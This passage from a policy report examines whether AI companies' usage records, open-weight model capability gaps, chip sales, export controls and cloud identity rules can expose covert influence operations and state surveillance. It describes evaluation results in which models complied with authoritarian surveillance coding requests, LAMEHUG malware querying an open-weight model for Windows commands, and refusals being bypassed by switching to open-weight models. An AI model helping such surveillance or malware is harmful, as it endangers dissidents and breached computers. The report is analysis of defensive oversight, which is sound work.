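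OpenAI also learned of the local models from this paperwork. The best available evidence that police in one province tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines is a monthly report that somebody pasted into OpenAI's chatbot. If the police did run these models locally, DeepSeek and Alibaba received no record of it.

If the user had asked a local copy of Qwen to polish the reports instead, the hashtag, the memes, the impostor accounts and the earlier findings by Meta and the Justice Department would still have been public. But OpenAI would not have learned about the plan, the staffing claims, the posters, the arrest or how the activities were connected. Like the Dark Clark operators, the user would have lost little by switching.

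GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported a similar lapse, in which Chinese propagandists had ChatGPT write performance reviews for their bosses. A member of the Peer Review cluster apparently did the same, and claimed in the review to have written phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or installing malicious software) for clients in China. People who hide an operation from the public may not think to hide their office paperwork too.

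But such lapses are an unreliable source. The news site CyberScoop notes that the "cyber special operations" case concerned a single account. According to the user, 300 people did this work in that province alone.

### Why the refusal did not stop the campaign

ChatGPT refused to advise the user, but the user did not need much advice. The plan already had six parts, and the user said the organisation had staff and thousands of social media accounts. Posting insults and writing complaints in someone else's name doesn't take rare expertise. A refusal may hinder someone who lacks the technical knowledge to build a weapon, but it hinders an organisation that wants a second opinion on a smear campaign much less.

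The user could also have asked another model. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, such as requests to build a surveillance system or to spread disinformation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request that stated its purpose directly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of these requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 has open weights, so a user whom ChatGPT refuses can run it on a private machine and ask the same question.

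The exact percentages may be unreliable or out of date, because other AI models scored the answers, Hall had not yet compared a sample with human judgements, and developers have since released newer models. Still, the difference between the most and least restrictive models was very large. One company's refusals protect a target only to the extent that every other capable model also refuses, and users can train refusals out of open-weight models.

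Even the stricter models helped when the purpose was visible only in the surrounding code. In Hall's hardest tests, the request was a routine programming job, but the code around it plainly served an authoritarian project. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in the database of a social credit system, which scores citizens on their behaviour, without raising concerns about the database's purpose. A Peer Review user had asked ChatGPT for the same sort of help a year earlier. Opus 4.6 once declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents, which shows that a model can detect such a purpose, but Hall describes this as very rare.

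Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that ChatGPT gave substantive surveillance guidance in response to 33 of 55 plainly worded requests. This seems to contradict Hall's result for GPT-5.4. The most likely explanation is that Hall's direct requests had openly authoritarian aims, whereas some of Hussain's could be ordinary technical work, such as a facial recognition system for several cameras. Hussain warns that the 55 requests do not represent surveillance requests in general, so the study cannot show how often ChatGPT would help a real security service.

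An airport might want the same camera system as a secret police force. A developer whose model refused to help either would turn away many lawful customers, and the police force could still use an open-weight model. Hall makes a similar point about officials who ask for help with "citizen engagement scoring". The request might come from a legitimate public service or a repressive one, and the model cannot distinguish between them.

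The refusal may have been more useful for alerting OpenAI than for hindering the user. If OpenAI had closed this account on the day of the refusal, it would not have received the status report. But while a provider waits, it keeps serving someone it has reason to suspect, and Takaichi's opponents were already at work.

### Police forces that run their own AI

OpenAI learned of both these cases because someone used a foreign chatbot for their work. A police force that watches its own population has little need for one, since it has its own staff and databases and can choose a domestic model.

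In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined how Chinese authorities use AI in policing, courts, prisons and censorship. They worked for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, and the Human Rights Foundation funded the work. In February 2025, the city of Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city, to help process that data. Many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. The bureau in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said its DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles' characteristics to help it deploy officers. The prison authority in Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to map prisoners' personal traits, communications and family backgrounds and to predict their behaviour.

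Local officials may have exaggerated in these announcements, because DeepSeek was fashionable in early 2025 and a bureau could gain credit for adopting it quickly. Ryan and colleagues judged that generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) was still at a relatively early stage in city surveillance, where other kinds of AI had been in use for years. In 2022, Chinese police traced people who had joined protests against Covid-19 lockdowns and visited them at home, including some who had covered their faces and never dealt with an officer. The police had facial recognition cameras and phone trackers for this, so outsiders would have learned nothing about it from chatbot companies' records, however complete.

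Much censorship, by contrast, runs on hosted services. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship systems to smaller Chinese companies, which must by law remove forbidden content. These systems can scan posts, flag violations and delete them within seconds. The sellers may well have usage records on their servers, but they must obey the same censorship laws as their customers and are unlikely to warn the people whose posts are deleted.

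Ryan and colleagues also read more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and concluded that the systems still depend on people for cultural and political judgement. They expect this dependence to shrink. If it does, fewer people will know from their own work which subjects the authorities have started to suppress.

Outsiders can detect some censorship by questioning a model. In an interview in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), the interviewee says that researchers at their institute showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest over abuses in Xinjiang, and that the model described people holding signs with "incorrect statements". Anyone with access to that model can repeat the test without seeing usage records.

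Governments elsewhere have adopted AI for surveillance too. Hussain's review of earlier research mentions Russia's Oculus system, which searches for banned content online and monitors people who share it. It also mentions Iranian agencies that use software to estimate public attitudes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and notes that police departments in the United States have also bought predictive systems. An American court or legislature may be able to obtain a police department's records, but a Chinese defendant has little chance of obtaining such records.

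### What would a warning be for?

A warning of a coup is early if it comes before the plotters act, but repression by an established government may have no comparable starting point. Police in Xinjiang were watching Uyghurs long before language models were available to them, so evidence that the surveillance was continuing would not serve as a warning. A useful warning would have to concern something new, such as a surveillance system under construction, another group of targets or an imminent move against a particular person.

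The best early evidence about a new system may come from outside the model. In 2023, the Shanghai town of Zhangjiang invited bids for an AI platform whose many functions included monitoring crowds in real time and raising an alarm. Baidu won the contract. An authority has to publish its requirements before a supplier can build the system, so a procurement notice can appear months before the first usage record. The Zhangjiang notice did not specify what sort of crowd would set off an alarm, but the operators' later instructions might.

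Usage records would be better at showing a change of target. A ministry might use a model to sort citizens' letters by subject, and an official might later add an instruction to list everyone who mentions a strike. The hardware, the software and the number of letters would stay the same, so only the prompt would show that an administrative tool was now being used for repression. If the model ran on the ministry's own server, the developer would not see that prompt.

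A warning about a person helps only if it reaches someone who can protect them. If a provider found a list of protest organisers in Berlin, it could tell the organisers or the German police. It could not help the young woman whose arrest the ChatGPT user described in this way, because the police who would normally receive the report had detained her.

Contractors' use of foreign chatbots occasionally reveals such work too, even if a ministry forbids its own officials to use them. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the accounts behind the campaign against American data centres probably belonged to staff at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government. OpenAI offers no access to its models from China, so the users connected through VPNs.

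Victims of repression in China have probably lost little early warning because of open weights. If DeepSeek had kept its models closed, Chinese police could still have bought access from DeepSeek or another domestic company, and that company would have been unable to alert dissidents or foreign journalists. The developer's view of usage helps victims even less when the state commissions the model. Ryan and colleagues found that commercial models handled Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages too poorly for the monitoring the authorities wanted. The government is therefore paying to develop better ones.

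The loss could be greater in a country with no AI industry of its own. Without open weights, its security service might have to rent a capable model from a foreign company, which could notice what the service was doing, refuse to continue and tell somebody outside the country. A downloaded model removes this possible check, although foreign providers would not always have objected and some might have welcomed the contract.

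## Why do users of local models still appear in hosted services' records?

An organisation that runs its own model may still use a hosted one for part of its work, as the users behind Peer Review and the "cyber special operations" reports apparently did. Whether others keep doing so depends on why they use hosted models and how much better those models are than the ones they can download.

### Why people use several models

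In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the operations it disrupted increasingly appeared to use more than one AI model. One of these operations, a Russian influence campaign called Stop News, made videos praising Russia's role in Africa. Its operators asked ChatGPT for a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces and asked for a prompt for each piece, apparently to feed to another company's video generator. ChatGPT then translated the whole script into French. OpenAI could not tell which service made the videos, but it could match the prompts to the finished scenes.

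Other users wanted help with languages. The people behind a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI thought these users gained fluency and speed but no new hacking abilities. People who can't read the language they are writing in can't check the result, so they have a reason to pay for a model they trust.

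The same accounts asked ChatGPT how they could use DeepSeek to collect targets' addresses from websites and write each target a tailored email. OpenAI doesn't know whether they went ahead. If they did, those questions may be its last record of that work.

Convenience explains some of the rest, because a subscription takes minutes to set up, while a private server needs money and someone to maintain it. Workers at a scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places, tasks that hardly require the best model available.

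Staff also choose tools for themselves. OpenAI thought the accounts it linked to Chinese government bodies belonged to individuals using ChatGPT for their own tasks, and saw no sign of large-scale adoption by the institutions. An agency that runs models on its own servers can still appear in OpenAI's records if an employee prefers to use ChatGPT.

Some users may divide their work among models on purpose. Asked why the Peer Review users mentioned so many models, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo suggested, "Maybe they wanted to break up their signal", according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*. Splitting the work gives each company less evidence, but it also leaves records with more companies, which can share what they find. After Anthropic exposed one influence operation, OpenAI connected it to the people behind A2Z, an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

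These cases suggest that people mix models, but they are weaker evidence that people mix hosted models with local ones. The Stop News video generator may well have been another hosted service, and DeepSeek offers its models through its own API as well as for download.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

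Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times with resampled test results and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grows to six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public, so the true gap may be larger.

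Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

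The newest figure is from October 2026, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

| Measurement | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Combined score from many kinds of test | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
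| AISI, July 2026 | A long attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined score for hacking | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI's figure fell from the six to ten months it had measured for models released during most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly from the three months in an earlier study. The two organisations use different tests, and neither set out to measure how well a model writes propaganda or sorts citizens' letters.

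All these figures describe the strongest open-weight models, which need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Someone with a single consumer graphics card has to use a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models of that size matched the best available performance within a year.

### When a few months still matter

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives people a reason to use a hosted model, but only for tasks their local one can't do. Suppose a closed model first does a task on 1 January and open-weight models follow six months later. An organisation with its own servers must use the hosted model or wait until July. If it needs the work done for an April election, it can't wait, so its requests will pass through a company's servers. If the lag shrank to two months, the organisation could do the same work privately from the start of March.

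Open-weight models are already more than good enough for many political tasks. The Peer Review tool relied on a small Llama model from 2024, and any current open-weight model can polish a report or translate a leaflet. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding work that companies buy from Anthropic. People now use hosted services for tasks like these mainly out of habit and convenience, and an organisation could end that by ordering its staff to use local models.

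Hacking is different because models' ability has improved in sudden jumps. AISI saw two of the largest jumps in April 2026, when it tested the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, released that July, had not caught up. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the American government's AI testing centre, tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that let the attacker run any program, while Kimi K3 did this with none. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

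A security service that wanted to break into dissidents' computers might therefore still want a closed model. But the two institutes tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, while ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A hacker would have to weigh a more capable model that may refuse and report them against a weaker one that helps.

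The weaker model may also be good enough. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw because the fix points to the problem.

### Records held by companies that host open-weight models

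Some people who use open-weight models lack a machine that can run them. Those who use a third-party host leave records with it, and the host can refuse to serve them. But AISI notes that nobody can apply monitoring and bans universally once the weights are public, and a customer banned by one host can use the same model through another.

Russian hackers appear to have used such a host to spy on Ukrainian officials. On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, received reports of emails that impersonated ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). The emails went to government bodies and carried a malicious program called LAMEHUG, one version of which was disguised as an AI image generator.

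The malicious program LAMEHUG contained descriptions of tasks, whereas most malicious programs contain the commands they will run. It sent these descriptions through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, which replied with one-line Windows commands. LAMEHUG ran the commands on the victim's computer and sent the results to servers the attackers controlled, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* says the program collected details of the computer and its network connections, then searched the desktop, documents and downloads folders for files to steal. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that it says Russia's special services control.

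The attackers had a practical reason to use a host. A model with 32 billion weights is about 32 gigabytes, far too large to email or to run unnoticed on an official's laptop. They could have run it on their own server, but a connection from a ministry to Hugging Face probably looks less suspicious than one to an unknown address.

A host in this position could hold unusually useful records. The requests came from infected computers, so their internet addresses would identify victims, whom the host or the authorities could warn. The attackers' access keys would lead to the accounts they had registered, although these might carry false names. The host could also cancel the keys, which would stop LAMEHUG from receiving further commands. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, investigators would have had to find and seize it to learn as much.

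All this depends on the host keeping the requests and noticing something odd about them, but asking for a command that lists a computer's hardware is routine for anyone who manages office machines. LAMEHUG shows what a host might be able to see, but it isn't an example of a host giving the first warning, because CERT-UA's investigation began with the emails.

### Distillation as a visible step

Some developers of open-weight models appear in a competitor's records before anyone downloads their models, because they used the competitor's hosted service to collect answers for training. Anthropic described such campaigns in February 2026 and traced more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and most of the rest to MiniMax.

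Anthropic could infer a good deal about models still in development. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that version within 24 hours. DeepSeek used its accounts to ask for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to teach its models to steer people away from censored subjects. Someone who downloaded the finished model could notice the evasive answers but would have no record of how DeepSeek had produced them.

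A later Anthropic report covered at least seven Chinese companies and much larger numbers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, which Alibaba allegedly used to train several versions of Qwen. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent almost three million requests a day, or roughly 850 each, which is more than most people would type. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond when CNBC asked about the accusations.

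These records concern the companies that build models. A ministry that downloads Qwen and runs it privately doesn't need to contact Anthropic, however much of Claude's output was used to train Qwen. A political group might appear in Anthropic's records if it collected Claude's answers to fine-tune its own model, but it could need far fewer answers than Alibaba did, which would make it harder to notice. It would be harder still to notice if it bought the answers from someone else. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on Claude transcripts from outside data vendors. If so, Anthropic's customer records would list the vendors.

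Anthropic received some users' requests by accident. It says Moonshot secretly sent Claude nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One came from a user Anthropic considered likely to belong to the Chinese military. The user asked whether a person followed across hundreds of security cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. The requests Chinese companies relayed also included material from a Chinese police case-management system.

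If Anthropic is right, an American company that does not serve China saw Chinese surveillance work that users had meant for a Chinese provider. But those users had sent their requests to a hosted service. If they had run Kimi's weights on their own server, Moonshot would not have received the requests and could not have passed them on.

### How many operations never touch a hosted service?

OpenAI could investigate the operations in its threat reports because they all used an OpenAI product. The reports therefore can't show what share of people with local models also use hosted ones.

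The public learns of a case only if the group uses the service, the company notices, and the company decides to publish. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. That could be about 40 percent of the hostile networks that used ChatGPT, if there were 100, or about 4 percent, if there were 1,000. The count excludes networks that used only local models, so it can't be used to estimate how many of those there were.

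The published cases probably also overrepresent careless people. Someone who pastes an internal police report into a foreign chatbot is easier to catch than someone who asks it for an occasional translation. OpenAI called its findings on Chinese government users a "limited snapshot" of how these users use different models.

A better estimate would start from operations that outsiders had discovered without an AI company's help. Each provider could then search its records for them. OpenAI's phishing case shows that such a match is possible. Two security companies had already described the hackers, and at least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. If outsiders had found 50 operations and providers could trace 20 of them in their records, at least 40 percent would have used a hosted service at some point.

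The other 30 would be harder to interpret, because they might have run local models, bought access through a reseller or used no AI at all. Outsiders are also more likely to discover a phishing campaign, whose recipients can report the emails, than a ministry that sorts letters on its own server. Even this estimate would therefore be of little use for measuring repression.

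## Can chips, cloud accounts or electricity use reveal a local deployment?

A ministry that sorts letters on its own server doesn't appear in an AI company's records, but a vendor sold it the server and a utility supplies its electricity. Whether a vendor, cloud company or utility could notice anything unusual depends on how much hardware the work needs. Most of the political uses described so far need little.

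### How much hardware does a model need?

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly use one or two bytes per weight, and users often compress a model to half a byte (four bits) per weight, with some loss of quality. The computer also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of requests it handles at once.

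Each token takes roughly two calculations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight the model uses. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the Peer Review code, uses all of its 8 billion weights for each token. Amazon's Ergo uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion. Ergo therefore needs about 140 times as much memory as Llama but only about seven times as much computation per token.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ergo |
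|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights at two bytes each | 16 GB | 2,200 GB |
| Memory for weights at half a byte each | 4 GB | 550 GB |
| Calculations per token | 16 billion | 110 billion |
| Hardware that could run it | One gaming card | One server with eight data-centre chips |
| Maximum power draw | About 0.6 kW | About 10 kW |
| Rough price in 2025 | $2,000 | $300,000 to $500,000 |

The gaming card in the table is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia launched it in January 2025 at $1,999 and rates it at up to 575 watts. The server has eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. Nvidia rates its own version of the server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. Server prices vary by seller and over time, so the range is only a guide.

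Many people already run models on modest machines. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of model servers publicly reachable over the internet, found that 72 percent of the model versions it observed used compressed four-bit formats. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion weights.

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced malicious actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. That would exclude an individual hobbyist, but a ministry, a political party or a wealthy donor can afford half a million dollars, so cost is a weaker barrier to political misuse.

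### Three workloads

The number of machines an organisation needs depends on how fast they work. A model reads faster than it writes, because it can process many tokens of existing text at once but must write its answer one token at a time. We assume that the gaming card, running Llama, reads 3,000 tokens a second and writes 500 across all the requests it is handling, and that the server, running Ergo, reads 20,000 and writes 3,000.

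The server speeds are cautious estimates. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its eight-chip servers generated an average of 14,800 tokens a second with a model that uses 37 billion weights per token. The equivalent for Ergo would be about 10,000 tokens a second, but few organisations have engineers as good as DeepSeek's. If real speeds were twice as high as estimated, the work would need half as many machines wherever speed is the limit.

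**Posts for a 300-person unit.** One ChatGPT user claimed that a Chinese province had 300 operators. Suppose each operator publishes 100 posts a day and chooses each one from five drafts, so the model writes 150,000 drafts a day. If each draft is 100 tokens long and needs 400 tokens of instructions, the model writes 15 million tokens and reads 60 million. A single gaming card could do this in about 14 hours, and the server in just over two.

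If a million people each send 50 messages of 40 tokens a day, they produce 2 billion tokens. Suppose a model reads each person's messages for the day together, along with 400 tokens of instructions, and writes a 20-token summary. It would read 2.4 billion tokens a day and write 20 million, which would take ten gaming cards or two servers running around the clock.

**Ten thousand AI agents.** An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a database. If each agent reads 100 new tokens a second, writes 30 and keeps 50,000 tokens of earlier work in memory, writing would occupy 100 servers and reading another 50. At an assumed 100 kilobytes per token, the agents would also need 50 terabytes of working memory, which 150 servers have to spare. With the small Llama model, the organisation would still need 2,500 cards, because each card has enough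 working memory for only about four agents.

The table adds a fourth case, in which a government reads the messages of 50 million people, roughly the population of South Korea. The power figures are for the version with Ergo and include an extra 30 percent for cooling.

| Workload | With Llama 3.1 8B | With Ergo | Power with Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts for 300 operators | 1 card | 1 server | 13 kW |
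| Messages from 1 million people | 10 cards | 2 servers | 27 kW |
| Messages from 50 million people | About 490 cards | 74 servers | About 1 MW |
| 10,000 agents at once | 2,500 cards | 150 servers | About 2 MW |

One desktop computer could write the unit's posts, and nobody outside the office would have a reason to notice it. Two servers would use more electricity than 20 typical American homes, which would stand out in a small flat but not in a ministry's server room. Using Ergo to read the messages of 50 million people would require buying tens of millions of dollars of equipment and a room with its own power supply and cooling. A seller or utility would probably notice an order of that size.

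An organisation could also use less hardware by having Llama read everything and pass only the most suspicious one percent to Ergo. Ten cards and one server would then cover a million people. It is harder to reduce the hardware needed for ten thousand agents, the case closest to a plot in which AI does the work of officials. The hardware would therefore be most visible in the kind of plot that needs the fewest people.

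Even then, observers would learn only how much computing the organisation could do. An insurer that reads claims and a service that reads private messages could each buy 74 of the same servers and use the same amount of power.

### Chip sales and export licences

Chipmakers, server manufacturers and resellers hold the sales records. The American government receives some of these records through export controls, which require companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before they send certain goods to certain places.

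The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended these controls in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires companies to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on to prohibited users. The rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

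Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company don't need a licence in those five countries, but the supplier must report the shipments every month. The reports include the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, any further users, the product, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An investigator with access to these reports could learn that a company in São Paulo had received 600 chips, but not what it did with them.

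Licences can be a misleading guide to who has the chips, because approved chips may never ship. A congressional committee chair released records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200 chips to China.

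Congress may tighten the controls further. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the act in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Neither house had voted on the final text when the article appeared.

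Export records leave out sales within the United States, so they would not show what an American police department or federal agency bought from a domestic supplier. They would also omit chips bought before the export controls existed and most purchases of ordinary laptops.

They do not cover Chinese chips either. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, claims that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators (chips designed for AI work) in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The column gives no source and argues against new export controls, so the exact figure may be unreliable. But a Chinese police bureau would need far fewer chips. If it bought a few dozen from Huawei, the records would be in China, available to the government but not to its critics.

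### Smuggled chips

Smuggling puts more chips in places that sales records don't show. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that Nvidia's restricted B300 chips had recently been found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

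An investigation can move slowly even when the suspect is a large, well-known customer. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times account that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, until 23 November 2026.

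These cases were discovered partly because they involved so many chips. Someone smuggling one eight-chip server would leave far less evidence. Insiders may be the best source on small shipments. In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). The House still had to approve it.

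Smuggling investigations also do little to reveal local deployments. They can show that a chip went to a prohibited buyer, but a security service that is free to buy chips has no reason to smuggle them.

### Can a chip report where it is?

The Chip Security Act would require companies to check that advanced chips sent abroad haven't gone on to a country of concern. Congressional leaders approved it for the defence bill together with the AI Overwatch Act, so its status was equally uncertain in early December.

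The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of checks. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips, and "ping-based" location checks.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long it takes to get back an answer that only that chip could have produced. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Checks from several servers narrow down the area. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. The method is accurate enough to suggest that a chip sold to Malaysia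 is in northern China, but not to identify the building or the person using the chip.

Inspections can confirm that a chip is in a particular building, but only if the owner can't prepare for them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the Act's March 2026 text allows "periodic" audits and doesn't require surprise visits, so an owner could move illicit equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the text directly, and the worry is sensible. The March text also gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement.

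The bill's opponents doubt that the technology works, and the American chip industry's trade association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But at the end of November, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. This weakens the claim that location checks may be infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

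Location checks would not reveal most of the political uses covered in this report. They would apply only to chips exported after the requirement took effect, and a chip on an isolated network can't respond to a ping. A missing response might prompt an inspection, but lawful users such as intelligence agencies run isolated networks too. Most importantly, the checks are designed to detect chips that have moved to the wrong country. A government that buys chips legally, keeps them at the approved address and uses them to read its opponents' messages would pass the check.

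The bill also wouldn't give the US government a way to switch a chip off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill doesn't require a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area).

### What cloud companies know about customers who rent machines

Someone who can't buy a server can rent one. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting the eight-chip server for the 2.2 hours it needs to write the 300-person unit's daily posts would cost about $53. The cloud company would have the customer's name or alias, payment details and connection times, but not necessarily the prompts.

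#### A proposed identity rule

American law doesn't appear to have a general rule requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one in January 2024 that would have required American providers of computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to run customer identification programmes. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a statement by CDT, a Washington civil-liberties group, says these businesses would have had to keep foreign users' names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses, with the time of each access.

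Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no steps after the consultation closed in April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* marks the proposal as not enacted, though its copy of the text is from March 2025.

Even if the proposal had become law, it would have revealed little about local models. Providers would have had to alert the government when a foreign customer might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A customer who downloads a finished model has no need to train one, so nothing in the rule would have drawn attention to them, even though identity records would have existed.

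CDT objected that the proposal would force providers to hand over information that, under American privacy law, the government can obtain only with a subpoena or other legal process. It also warned that long retention might conflict with European data-protection law. These objections matter especially here because a register of who rents computing power would help a government that wanted to find its critics' servers.

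#### The rule on remote access

BIS previously did not treat renting out computing power as an export, so a company in China could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over such rentals. It passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but had not become law by late November. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

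BIS acted without the new law. Its November rule requires a licence for advanced chips that will serve any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

Under the rule, exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, even though the exporters never deal with those customers directly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. An investigator could follow the resulting records from the chipmaker to the data centre and then to the tenant.

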